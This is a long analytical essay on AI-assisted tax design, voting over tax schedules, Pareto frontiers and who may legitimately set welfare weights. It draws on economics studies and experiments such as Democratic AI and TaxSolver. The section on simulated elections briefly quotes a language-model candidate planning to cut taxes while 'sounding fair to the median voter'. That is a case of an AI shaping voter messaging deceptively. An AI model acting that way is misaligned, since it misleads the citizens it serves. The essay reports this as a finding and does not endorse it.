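Luo and colleagues distinguish inequality in pay from inequality in capital income, which governments find hard to tax. If the rich get richer through income the government can't tax, a higher tax rate brings the median voter little of the gain. Luo and colleagues argue that inequality in capital income therefore leads to smaller government.

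Voters also choose parties for their positions on immigration, religion or war, and rich people can influence policy through donations and lobbying. The surveys showed that many people care about fairness as well as their own tax bills. All these explanations are plausible, and several may be true at once. I would use the model to work out what a selfish majority would want, but not to predict what a government will do.

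### Voting on a whole schedule

A progressive tax has a different rate in each bracket, so voting on the whole schedule resembles voting on how to divide a dollar, where every proposal loses to some other proposal. *On the Political Economy of Nonlinear Income Taxation*, a set of conference slides, calls this Condorcet's paradox "with a vengeance" because there are infinitely many ways to vary a schedule.

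*Citizen Candidates and Voting Over Incentive-Compatible Nonlinear Income Tax Schedules* (Brett and Weymark, 2014) shows that voting can produce a winner if the schedules people can propose are limited. Everyone is a candidate and proposes the schedule that would be best for themselves, taking into account that people will change how much they work in response. If people don't work more to make up for lost income, preferences over these schedules are single-peaked, and the median earner's proposal wins.

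That proposal takes as much as possible from everyone above the median, so marginal rates there are the same as under maximin. Below the median, marginal rates are negative. To see why, suppose the government cuts the rate on income between $10,000 and $11,000 by one point and pays for this by lowering the equal payment everyone receives. The median earner saves the full $10 in tax. Her payment falls by less than $10, because people who earn under $10,000 save nothing but still help to pay for the cut. She therefore wants to keep cutting even when the rate is zero.

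At low incomes, a utilitarian planner wants nearly the opposite of what the median earner wants, with high marginal tax rates that help pay for a large guaranteed income. The median earner prefers a small guaranteed income because she gives zero weight to people with no earnings.

Her tax schedule is certain to win only against other people's selfish proposals. A candidate free to propose any schedule might beat it by taking a little from people near the middle and sharing it among everyone else.

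### Voting on one reform at a time

Governments rarely design a tax system from scratch, so *Politically Feasible Reforms of Nonlinear Tax Systems* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl, 2021) studies votes between the existing system and a single reform. A reform is monotonic if the change in people's tax bills always rises with income or always falls with it. A majority gains from a small monotonic reform if and only if the median earner does.

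The table shows how two reforms would affect the five people in the earlier example if nobody's earnings changed. The first cuts everyone's tax by 1 percent of their income and lowers the equal payment by $600. The second charges the median earner $400 and gives $100 to each of the other four.

| Income | Gain from the tax cut | Gain from charging the median earner |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −$500 | $100 |
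| $30,000 | −$300 | $100 |
| $45,000 | −$150 | −$400 |
| $65,000 | $50 | $100 |
| $150,000 | $900 | $100 |

The tax cut is monotonic, meaning that people with higher incomes do at least as well from it as people with lower incomes. Since the median earner loses, everyone poorer loses too. Charging the median earner is not monotonic, because people both poorer and richer than her gain at her expense, and these four people are a majority.

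Most real reforms are closer to the tax cut. Bierbrauer and colleagues found that 78 percent of 394 tax reforms in 33 rich countries since 2000 were monotonic, and most of the others were nearly so. In *Political feasibility of French income tax reforms 2002–2019*, Boyer, Takhedmit and Vanborre (2026) found that the median earner and the majority were on the same side in every major reform of the period. They take this as a sign that French politics has closely followed majority preferences. I think it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they count people as supporters if a simulation shows they gain. The theorem therefore already implies that the median earner and the majority will agree on any monotonic reform, including one that most people lose from.

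Majority votes on monotonic reforms can't cycle, because each successful reform leaves the median earner better off. An AI tax designer that proposed only such reforms would therefore avoid the cycles that Sher found with libertarian weights. But it would gradually move taxes toward the schedule the median earner would choose out of self-interest, with lower marginal rates below the median and higher ones above.

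Tax changes in the United States fit only half of this pattern. Marginal rates on low earnings fell as the earned income tax credit grew, but top rates fell too. Bierbrauer and colleagues suggest that top rates may already have been so high that raising them would have lost revenue. For that to be true at the top rate Diamond and Saez reported, the elasticity of taxable income would have to be about 0.9. Boyer and colleagues cite a review that puts the most credible estimates between 0.12 and 0.40, though one more recent study found about 1.2.

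A reform can also win a majority without raising welfare. In *Politically feasible reforms of non-linear tax systems*, Bierbrauer and Boyer (2017) consider a country with no taxes. A majority there would support either taxing the rich or lowering marginal rates on the poor below zero, but only taxing the rich would raise welfare.

### Democratic AI

In all these models, economists assume how people will vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at DeepMind, instead trained an AI system to win votes and then held the elections, which was the first test of the idea.

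Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one "head" player received 10 coins, and three "tail" players each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a referee divided it among the players.

Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules for dividing the fund. If the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

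| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three have drawbacks. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute more, but head players with much poorer partners did not.

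To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of earlier players had contributed. They also modelled how people vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was the total payout under each rule, divided by the player's own starting coins. The researchers then used reinforcement learning in simulated games to adjust a rule so that it won as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest standard rival. They tested the result on new people and repeated the process with the new data.

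This objective implies welfare weights, though nobody chose them as a principle of fairness. When tail players have 2 coins and the head player has 10, an extra coin raises a tail player's relative payout five times as much as the head player's. If both are equally undecided, the coin therefore does five times as much to win the tail player's vote, which is the same ratio that inverse-income weights would give. A player who is almost certain to vote one way has almost no weight.

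The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. New groups played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to play under again.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Trained human referees | 62% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
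| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They rewarded tail players too little for contributing generously.

When players started with unequal numbers of coins, the rule trained on selfish simulated players gave most of the fund to those who started with fewer. Real players who started with more soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. A designer that relies on simulated taxpayers, as the AI Economist does, could make a similar mistake.

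The AI's rule won 64.5 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when everyone started with the same number of coins. Under the most unequal conditions, where redistribution matters most, it won only 47.4 percent, which was not reliably different from a tie.

The referee's task was also easier than a tax office's, because it was given the number of coins each player started with. Paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute is like taxing people according to how much of their ability they use, which Mirrlees's planner can't do because it can't observe ability.

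### What the players were not asked

The players knew the referees only as A and B. Nobody told them that one was an AI system, and they had to learn each referee's rule from experience. After voting, they answered seven questions, such as which referee would be fairer, more predictable, or better for the majority. Koster and colleagues list all seven in the preprint.

Players weren't asked whether an AI system should divide the money, how much of the total was worth giving up for equality, or whether the rule should make up for the luck of starting with fewer coins. They also couldn't propose a third rule. Because they already knew how many coins they would get, their votes reflect both self-interest and views about fairness. A tail player who chose the AI's rule may have thought it fair or may just have earned more under it.

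Each referee's chance of returning equaled its share of the group's four votes, so voters had little reason to misreport which referee they wanted. This amounts to the random dictatorship described in the previous section.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which referees were human. They say their results don't support "AI government" and present the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives would still have to adopt.

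*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people vote on how to share a fund without help from AI. Groups of five play 25 rounds, and each player starts each round with 10 units of money. Voting is free in some groups and costs one or three units in others. Koster's players voted for free, so their results can't show what would happen if poorer people didn't vote.

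### When simulated workers elect the planner

In one version of the LLM Economist, simulated workers played by language models elect a planner every tax year. Each candidate writes a platform and proposes a tax schedule. One candidate's published reasoning describes a plan to cut middle-bracket rates while "sounding fair to the median voter".

Karten and colleagues found that, with three workers, two kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a poor one did. The run with a hundred workers looks far from stable, although Karten and colleagues say that elections stabilize long-run outcomes.

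One small language model played all the workers, and its votes may not resemble those of the people in the biographies. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares language models with people in six games where one player chooses between two ways to split money with another. People were divided in all but one game, where one option was plainly worse. Without special adjustment, the language model strongly favoured the same side in nearly every game.

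Better simulations could fix this, but they wouldn't give a tax the consent of the people who pay it. A doctor who can predict perfectly that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her, because the decision is hers. Likewise, when a language model simulates a 32-year-old entrepreneur's vote, no real entrepreneur has consented to the tax. Real voters can also change their minds after hearing the arguments and remove a government whose taxes turn out badly. Koster and colleagues used simulated voters to search for a rule, but they let real people decide whether it was better than the alternatives.

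## Could the system show the trade-offs and leave the choice to others?

An AI tax designer could search for the best available combinations of several goals, such as output and equality, and let an accountable body such as a legislature choose among them. That way, no one would have to decide how to weigh the goals before the system starts work.

Suppose a simulation gives five tax policies the scores below. Output is total income, with policy A's set at 100, and equality is one minus the Gini index.

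| Policy | Output | Equality | Output × equality | Objective that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 50.0 | Highest output |
| B | 92 | 0.55 | 50.6 | Highest equality with output of at least 90 |
| C | 85 | 0.65 | 55.3 | Equality-times-productivity |
| D | 80 | 0.62 | 49.6 | None of these |
| E | 60 | 0.75 | 45.0 | Highest equality |

C dominates D because it has more output and more equality, so the system can drop D from the list. The other four policies form the frontier, since moving between any two of them improves one goal and worsens the other. E would also rank highest under the logarithmic score that Guo and colleagues gave their simulated governments.

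Whoever chooses from the list still chooses weights. A legislature that prefers C to A gives up 15 units of output for 0.15 of equality, so it values each 0.01 of equality at one unit of output or more. If it also prefers C to E, it values each 0.01 at no more than 2.5 units. The advantage of the list is that legislators see how much output or equality they would give up before they choose, whereas a system with a fixed objective picks one point on the same frontier without showing the rest. In the *Tax Salience* (2026) model, for example, each tax rate produces exactly one level of equality, and a utilitarian's best policy is the point where the frontier touches the highest attainable curve of equal welfare.

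### How to compute a frontier

The most common method is to sweep the weights. The designer scores every policy as output plus w for each 0.01 of equality, and finds the best policy for each of many values of w. In the table, A is best when w is below 1, C between 1 and 2.5, and E above 2.5.

B never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the value of w. When w is exactly 1, A and C both score 150 and B scores 147. On a graph of output against equality, the frontier curves inward at B, so B lies behind the straight line from A to C. Policies with the same weighted sum also lie on a straight line, and as that line moves outward, it always passes B before it has passed both A and C. A defender of weighted sums could argue that B is unnecessary, since using A in half of all years and C in the rest would average 92.5 for output and 0.575 for equality, but people would then have to live with taxes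 that kept changing.

Setting a floor for one goal avoids the problem. If the designer looks for the most equal policy with output of at least 95, it finds A. A floor of 90 gives B, 85 gives C and 60 gives E.

Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weights in a simulation of the climate and the world economy. Twelve regions chose how much to save and how far to cut emissions each year from 2015 to 2300. Every region received the same two rewards, one for a cooler planet and one for global output. The researchers trained policies for 100 weightings, with ten sets of random numbers, and 22 policies remained after they removed the dominated ones. One slightly outperformed the policy from a standard climate-economy model on both goals. The training method requires a weighted sum, so it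 can miss policies like B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 22 policies as an approximation to the frontier, not a full list.

Training a planner for every weighting takes a lot of compute, which may be why tax simulations usually try only a few objectives. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses three in one simulated economy: faster GDP growth, less inequality, and a combination of the two. Newer methods could cover more weightings with less compute. The method in *PA2D-MORL* (2026) finds the largest gaps in a computed trade-off frontier and fine-tunes nearby policies to fill them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one model given the desired weights in its prompt can trace a frontier comparable to that of models trained separately for each weighting.

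*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves a trained system unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of its actions, using a second network that estimates how each action would affect a fairness objective. The method would be harder to apply to taxes, because simulated workers trained under one tax schedule would have to adjust to the new one before anyone could judge it.

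### Guarantees in place of weights

Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka (2025), in *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem*, apply the floor method to real tax law. The Dutch finance ministry uses their open-source software, TaxSolver, to assess income tax reforms. Negotiators first agree on guarantees, such as a limit on any household's losses. The software then finds the rates, thresholds and benefits that best achieve a further goal, or proves that no reform in its model can meet all the guarantees.

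Verhagen and colleagues showed this with 15 Dutch tax rules and a simulated population of 13,500 taxpayers. Some people in the Netherlands face marginal rates above 80 percent because several benefits shrink at once as they earn more. The researchers capped marginal rates at 65 or 75 percent, let no household lose more than 5 percent of its net income, and kept the budget within narrow limits. The resulting reform needed only nine rules with the 65 percent cap and eight with the 75 percent cap.

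They then tried 92 combinations of guarantees and found that 21 were impossible. For example, no reform could cap marginal rates at 55 percent and preserve 96 percent of every household's income within the budget limit. The software identified the conflicting constraints as the cap, the budget limit and the income guarantees of 22 households. Relaxing any one of these would have made a reform possible. Stricter guarantees usually made the tax code more complicated without reducing revenue, a trade-off that negotiators might not have expected.

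### Efficient for goals or for people?

A frontier of goals such as output and equality differs from Pareto efficiency, which depends on how well off each person is. D is worse than C on both goals, but it could still give the poorest fifth more money than C does if most of D's inequality comes from a few very high incomes. Replacing D with C would then hurt the poorest people, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

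A policy can also be on the frontier of goals without being Pareto efficient. Suppose E taxes top earners above the revenue-maximizing rate. Lowering that rate could make everyone better off, but if most of the gain went to the top, equality would fall, so the new policy would not dominate E in the table.

Some researchers map the trade-offs between groups of people. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic that estimates which policies can't be changed to help one group without hurting another, then picks the least unfair. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare and how to measure unfairness.

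### What efficiency alone can settle

*Pareto Efficient Income Taxation* (Werning 2007) develops a test for whether a tax schedule is Pareto efficient. The test uses the income distribution and people's responses to taxes, but it doesn't need welfare weights. It rules out many schedules but still leaves many to choose from. If people don't work more to make up for lost income, the test's upper limit for the top rate equals the revenue-maximizing rate, which was 73 percent in the earlier example. A planner who wants a top rate of 20 percent and one who wants 70 percent could therefore both propose schedules that pass.

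The result also depends on the elasticity of labour supply. Werning applied the test to US tax returns from 1979 to 1990, treating the tax system as a flat 30 percent tax. The system failed at middle and high incomes with an elasticity of 1 and passed with an elasticity of 0.5, although Werning had also changed the assumption about whether people work more when a tax makes them poorer. *On the Efficiency of Equal Sacrifice Income Tax Schedules* uses Werning's approach to examine taxes that impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, and finds them inefficient only at very high incomes.

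Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, ask what to change when a tax system is inefficient. Suppose the government raises the marginal rate in a narrow band of income, so that everyone earning above the band pays an extra $1. Let R be the extra revenue per member of the population, after people have adjusted their work.

If R is negative, the increase loses money, and the government can make everyone better off by cutting the rate. If R is more than $1, the government can share out the revenue and give even the people who pay the tax more than they lost.

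There may be room for improvement even when R is between zero and $1 everywhere. Suppose R is 20 cents in one band and 30 cents in a higher one. The government can cut the rate in the lower band and raise it in the higher one, so that people between the bands pay $1 less and people above both pay the same as before. The cut costs 20 cents per person and the increase brings in 30, which leaves the government 10 cents to give each person.

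Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if R stays between zero and $1 and never rises with income, no small reform can make everyone better off, however many brackets it changes. This condition holds exactly when the system's implicit welfare weights are never negative.

They applied the test to single parents in the United States in 1974, using the benefit rules for a parent of two in California. Many faced marginal rates above 70 percent because they lost benefits as they earned more. R was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400 a year, so the government could have raised revenue by cutting rates there.

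The earned income tax credit of 1975 cut marginal rates by 10 percentage points on income up to $4,000 and raised them by 10 points on income from $4,000 to $8,000. Nobody's tax bill rose, but under the main assumptions the reform lost revenue. The calculation divides any loss equally among single parents, so those with no earnings would have been worse off. The reform would have made everyone better off if the elasticity of decisions about whether to work had been above 0.84, meaning they were more sensitive to taxes than the assumed 0.58 implies.

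A wider credit would have worked under the main assumptions. The best version cut rates on income between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them on income between $5,748 and $10,250. For each percentage point of change, it would have left over $12.60 per single parent, or $71 in 2021 prices. The 1979 expansion moved the credit in this direction and passed the test. For single people without children, the best reform would have gained only about one cent per person.

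*Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025) considers a variation in which the government changes a pollution tax and the income tax together so that everyone's total tax bill stays the same. If people then respond in ways that raise revenue, the government can share the extra money so that everyone benefits.

An AI tax designer could recommend reforms like these before anyone had agreed on the weights. But there are usually several such reforms, and Bierbrauer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best one requires an objective. They rank reforms by the smallest dollar gain that anyone is sure to receive, which amounts to applying maximin to gains. Even a reform that helps everyone can be objectionable. Werning notes that people may consider it morally unacceptable to tax someone's looks, even if the tax would allow a Pareto improvement.

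### Is a menu neutral?

The designers of a system that displays options without recommending one still influence the choice, because they decide which goals to display. *EconGym* (2025), a simulated economy for testing AI planners, scores 13 combinations of tax, pension and central-bank rules. Judged on GDP, welfare and the Gini index, only two are undominated. Saez's tax formula used alone is one of the 11 dominated combinations. Yet households consumed a third more and worked 6 percent less under that formula than under a policy that dominates it. When consumption is added as a fourth goal, the formula and two other combinations also become undominated.

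The choice of inequality index can have the same effect. If D gives the poorest people the most, an index that is sensitive enough to very low incomes would rank D above C. The other displayed scores can contain value judgements too. Verhagen and colleagues measured the complexity of a tax code by giving 10 points to a complex existing rule and one point to a new benefit for everyone. They call these numbers illustrative, but they give better scores to reforms that replace old rules. The guarantee that no household loses more than 5 percent also protects people according to what they have now, whether or not they got it fairly.

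Errors in the simulation can also change the list. In an example with 1,000 taxpayers, Verhagen and colleagues looked for the reform that raised the most revenue while meeting a set of income guarantees. Revenue was 7.5 percent above its current level if nobody responded to taxes, but 4.9 percent below it with an elasticity of 0.25. A designer that searches thousands of policies will also tend to select those whose scores the simulator overestimates.

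Then somebody has to shorten the list. Biswas and colleagues highlighted three of their 22 policies and labelled them "Climate", "Economic" and "Compromise". For the climate policy, they chose one that gave much more output than the lowest-temperature policy for slightly more warming. That choice is sensible, but it is also a judgement about how to weigh the two goals.

Such details probably affect what people choose. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding a dominated option to a choice between products draws people toward the option that dominates it. Leaving D in the table might therefore win votes for C. Itamar Simonson later found that people also favour options in the middle of the range. Most of these choices were about consumer goods, and legislators with advisers may be harder to sway. Biswas and colleagues say that studies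 with actual decision-makers are still needed.

A menu may also lead to more redistribution than a survey about transfers would, because choosing between A and E is like choosing between whole societies. In the studies Layard and Oparina reviewed, people gave more egalitarian answers to that kind of question.

The best reply is that a fixed objective requires all the same decisions about goals, indexes and simulators, plus a fixed set of weights. People can contest these decisions more easily when they can see them. A party that objects to the 5 percent limit on losses can ask for 10 percent, and TaxSolver can usually produce a new reform within minutes. If *Economic World Model* had shown its simulated welfare gains beside the accompanying fall in GDP, a legislature could have asked for something in between.

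This reply works only if people can also see what the designers left out. Someone who would have been best off under D can't argue for D if it never appears. The designers could publish the dominated policies and the likely error in each score, and let critics add goals and run the search again. Critics would need the code and enough computing power to do that. Poor people may have the most to lose from a missing goal, but they would probably have to rely on others to run the search for them.

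## Who may legitimately set the weights?

The legitimacy of welfare weights depends on whether the person or body that set them had the authority to bind people who think they are wrong. This is separate from whether the weights are right, which depends on what fairness requires and on how much money adds to people's well-being. Even if a parliament chose unfair weights and a programmer working alone chose exactly the right ones, taxpayers who disagreed would have more reason to accept the parliament's choice. Some taxpayers will always think the weights are wrong, because people disagree about how much inequality matters, who should count and whether hard work deserves a reward.

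### Where authority might come from

Elections give authority to people whom voters can remove. For that to work, voters must know who set the weights, and the winners of the next election must be able to change them. If a contractor writes a level of inequality aversion into a program and nobody publishes it, voters can't hold anyone responsible, even if an elected minister signed the contract.

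The philosopher John Rawls and others argue that laws should also rest on reasons that people with different religions and moral outlooks could accept. If a taxpayer asks why a dollar of hers counts for half as much as the average person's, she might accept the answer that she is well off and needs it less. A defender of equality-times-productivity could only tell her that just a quarter of the population is richer than she is, which is a much weaker reason.

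A taxpayer might also want to know why her tax rate is what it is. Zheng and colleagues concede that their simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax schedules. A government using such a system could defend the objective but would struggle to justify the rate in any particular bracket.

Supporters of deliberative democracy add that people must have a real chance to argue before they vote. People need to see how a policy affects each goal separately, and the government has to be willing to change the objective after hearing objections.

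People also defer to experts. A patient lets a pharmacist work out a dose because the pharmacist knows more and other pharmacists can check the answer. Economists can claim this kind of authority when they estimate the elasticity of taxable income. Their claim to set welfare weights is weaker, because a weight is partly a moral judgement.

### Can economists set half of each weight?

Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, divide the job in two. They think analysts should correct for the marginal utility of money, because it follows from people's own preferences, and estimating preferences is technical work. Extra concern for people who are badly off is a moral judgement, so they leave it to democratically accountable decision makers. (They call the first correction a "utility weight" and the second an "equity weight". The second is what earlier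 sections call a utility weight.)

For the first correction, they use the isoelastic formula:

weight = (median income / household's income)^ε

The average of 1,727 estimates of ε from 158 studies is 1.61. At that value, a dollar for a US household at the 10th percentile counts about seven times as much as one for a median household and 32 times as much as one for a household at the 90th percentile.

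They don't want analysts to apply the second correction at all, because a single score would hide what a policy does. Their example, with gains and losses in units of well-being, is as follows:

| Policy | Effect on the rich | Effect on the poor | Total | Total if the poor count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +100 | −25 | +75 | +50 |
| Second | −100 | +75 | −25 | +50 |

An official who saw only the last column couldn't tell that the first policy raises total well-being and widens the gap, while the second does the opposite. Acland and Greenberg would instead show the official each policy's break-even weight. The first policy is worth adopting if a gain for the poor counts for less than four times as much as the same gain for the rich, and the second if it counts for more than 1.33 times as much. Most officials could say whether their own weight is above or below each of these figures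 without naming it exactly.

This works well for a yes-or-no decision about one proposal. Acland and Greenberg warn that it doesn't work for choosing between two proposals, and an AI tax designer has to compare thousands. If an analyst leaves the second correction out of a road evaluation, the minister can still add it. But when a programmer leaves it out of an AI tax designer's objective, the system searches for the utilitarian schedule, and the minister never sees the schedules that would have ranked highest under a more egalitarian objective. Giving the minister a menu of options would reduce this problem.

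Hammitt argues that the first correction is not just technical, because analysts have to judge how fast the marginal utility of money falls. Acland and Greenberg themselves have to assume that no income group contains an unusually large share of people who get little well-being from what they pay for, and they accept that no evidence could test this assumption.

They also describe the range of ε estimates as fairly narrow, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.04. But a dollar for someone on $20,000 is worth about 7 times as much as a dollar for someone on $100,000 at the low end of that interval, and about 27 times as much at the high end. The interval also reflects only the variation among the estimates. Many of the studies infer well-being from choices about risk, and if that is a mistake, averaging their results won't correct it.

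The next table compares values of ε from several sources. The last column applies each value in the simplified economy from the section on inequality aversion, where the elasticity is 0.25.

| Source | Exponent | Value of a dollar for someone on $20,000, in dollars for someone on $100,000 | Best marginal rate at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' choices about strangers | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 26% to 39% |
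| UK guidance on discounting | 1.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| UK guidance on welfare weights | 1.3 | 8.1 | 55% |
| US guidance, 2023 to 2025 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 56% |
| Acland and Greenberg's average | 1.61 | 13.3 | 58% |

The first row covers both corrections, and the other rows cover only the one that Acland and Greenberg consider technical. Under their division of labour, analysts would therefore go well beyond the public's total preference for the poor before any elected official had expressed a view. The public may underestimate how much a dollar helps a poor person, but a correction this large still needs approval from someone accountable.

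Economists can still rule out values that make no sense and show the consequences of each remaining value. Manski quotes Paul Samuelson's view that an economist may study the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". But Manski worries that economists sometimes choose a social welfare function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

### What happens when ministries choose

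Finance ministries have the staff to set the weights, and a minister is accountable for the work. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, quoted by Acland and Greenberg, wrote that an unelected official might still feel it was "democratically illegitimate" to specify weights. Acland and Greenberg would make an exception for officials whom a statute or an elected leader has told to decide on society's behalf, but not for analysts.

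HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising proposals, allows officials to use welfare weights with an exponent of 1.3. A gain of £100 counts as £246 if it goes to a group with half the national median income, and £41 if it goes to a group with twice the median. Officials who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures, and decision makers then judge how much the distribution matters. This procedure meets the deliberative demand fairly well, at least inside government, but the weights are for comparing options such as two railway routes, a much smaller job than designing the tax system.

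However, in its guidance on discounting, HM Treasury uses an exponent of 1.0 for nearly the same quantity, after listing estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The formula, which also appears in HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, is

discount rate = 0.5% + (exponent × 2% growth) + 1%

With an exponent of 1.0, this gives the official rate of 3.5 percent. With 1.3, it would give 4.1 percent, and £1 in 30 years would count for 30p today instead of 36p. An official appraising a flood defence therefore uses one exponent to compare rich and poor people now, and another to compare people now with richer people later. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the Treasury can set both exponents without a vote in Parliament.

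In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, added optional weights with an exponent of 1.4 to its guidance, Circular A-4. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation, supported them. It complained that the official analysis of a 2019 Trump administration proposal to restrict food assistance showed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from recipients to the government. With the 2023 weights, a $1 billion loss to households on a third of the median income would have counted as $4.7 billion.

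All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights, so OMB could hardly claim expert consensus. According to Robinson's *Guidance is not enough*, OMB published a draft in April 2023 and the final version that November, and the new Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The president's order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), told OMB's director to restore the 2003 text but did not mention weights.

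The reversal was legitimate in one sense, because voters had elected a new president who had the power to change the guidance. But neither administration had to defend a value of the exponent in Congress, and the weights lasted less than 15 months. The 2003 text also uses weights, since adding up dollars without adjusting them gives everyone the same weight.

Weights in guidance can only influence tax decisions, because a legislature still has to pass the taxes. If Congress had let an AI system set tax rates using OMB's weights, the same order could have changed everyone's taxes. In the simplified economy, switching from an exponent of 1.4 to equal weights lowers the best marginal tax rate at the median from 56 percent to zero.

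### Developers, and the model itself

If nobody in government specifies an objective, the developers' default will probably remain. Zheng and colleagues wrote both objectives they tested in the AI Economist. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger version of the system to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system". A simulation that leaves out some communities or kinds of worker could have a similar effect by accident.

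Zheng's team published their code and asked two outside reviewers, a law professor and a specialist at the World Economic Forum, to assess the ethical risks. Both thought the research was safe to publish, but that does not settle whether inverse-income weights are fair. Open code helps only if someone notices what the objective implies, and few readers would guess from the name that equality-times-productivity gives the richest person a weight of zero.

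A company that sold one system to ten countries could give all ten the same weights, even though their voters disagree about them. It might also prefer an objective that is easy to optimize. Guo and colleagues, for example, took a logarithm to keep training manageable and gave the richest person a negative weight. Still, developers know best what their code does, and somebody has to write a first version. A government can hire them and then check their work.

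Developers of general-purpose language models have tried to limit their own influence on political questions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political issues and generally not to volunteer its own opinions about them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, puts faithfulness to human intent first, within limits that OpenAI sets. A model acting in this spirit, if asked for "the best taxes", would ask what the government wanted to achieve or show which taxes would best serve each of several objectives.

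A model wouldn't have the authority to set the weights for people who disagree with it, even if it became a better judge of fairness than people are, because they couldn't vote it out or hold it accountable for a mistake. Its values would also come largely from the company that trained it, and the experiments with task allocation showed that a prompt can easily shift them. A minister who wanted an unpopular tax could look for a prompt that led the model to recommend it, and then blame the model. Officials could still have reason to ask for its advice if its judgment were better than theirs. It may have read more economics and philosophy than any of them, and it pays no tax and faces no election.

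Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use in real policy. TaxSolver does assess real reforms, but it is conventional optimization software.

### Citizens' assemblies and courts

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members have more time to think about a trade-off than survey respondents do, and they don't need donors or party approval. They could work through examples like the leaky transfer until they understood what a value of γ meant.

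But nobody elected the assembly's members, and citizens who weren't selected can't remove them. The result also depends partly on who happens to be selected. If 54 percent of the public would approve the leaky transfer, an assembly of 100 randomly chosen people would fail to produce a majority for it about one time in four, even if nobody changed their mind. Discussion might make the result better or worse, depending on who chose the speakers. Ireland addressed the assembly's lack of authority by having it make recommendations on abortion and then putting the question to all voters in a 2018 referendum.

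Courts can protect people whom a majority would ignore, but judges usually rule on one dispute at a time and have no special knowledge of how much inequality is acceptable. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax for the "general Welfare", but Manski points out that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has clarified what that phrase means.

Judges are better placed to insist on reasons and minimum protections. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the government's method of calculating basic welfare benefits. It required the legislature to use a transparent method to work out what people need to live on, but didn't set a new amount itself. A US appeals court overturned an energy regulation because OMB hadn't explained the discount rate behind it. Courts could likewise reject an unexplained exponent γ, or welfare weights that depend on race, without choosing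 γ themselves.

### Should legislatures vote on weights?

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide, because voters elect them and they already pass tax laws. But they vote on tax schedules, not on weights, and legislators can agree on a schedule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The top-rate formula, with *a* at 1.5, gives an example:

| Legislator | Welfare weight for top earners | Elasticity the legislator believes in | Preferred top rate |
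|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Ben | 0.72 | 0.25 | 43% |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.25 | 73% |

If they vote on the top rate, 43 percent wins by two to one. If they instead vote separately on the weight and the elasticity, a weight of zero and an elasticity of 0.25 win, and the formula gives a top rate of 73 percent, which only Cleo wants. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma.

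A supporter of voting on weights could argue that 73 percent is the better answer because, if the elasticity is 0.25, Ana is mistaken about what her own values imply. On this view, legislators should vote on the weights and leave the elasticity to economists. This argument is good where the evidence is strong, but estimates of the elasticity vary, and Ana may reasonably doubt the economists' figure.

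Voting on weights would also make some positions harder to hide. The Dutch socialists' tax plan, for example, implied that a euro matters more to someone on a middle income than to someone poor, which a socialist would be embarrassed to propose openly.

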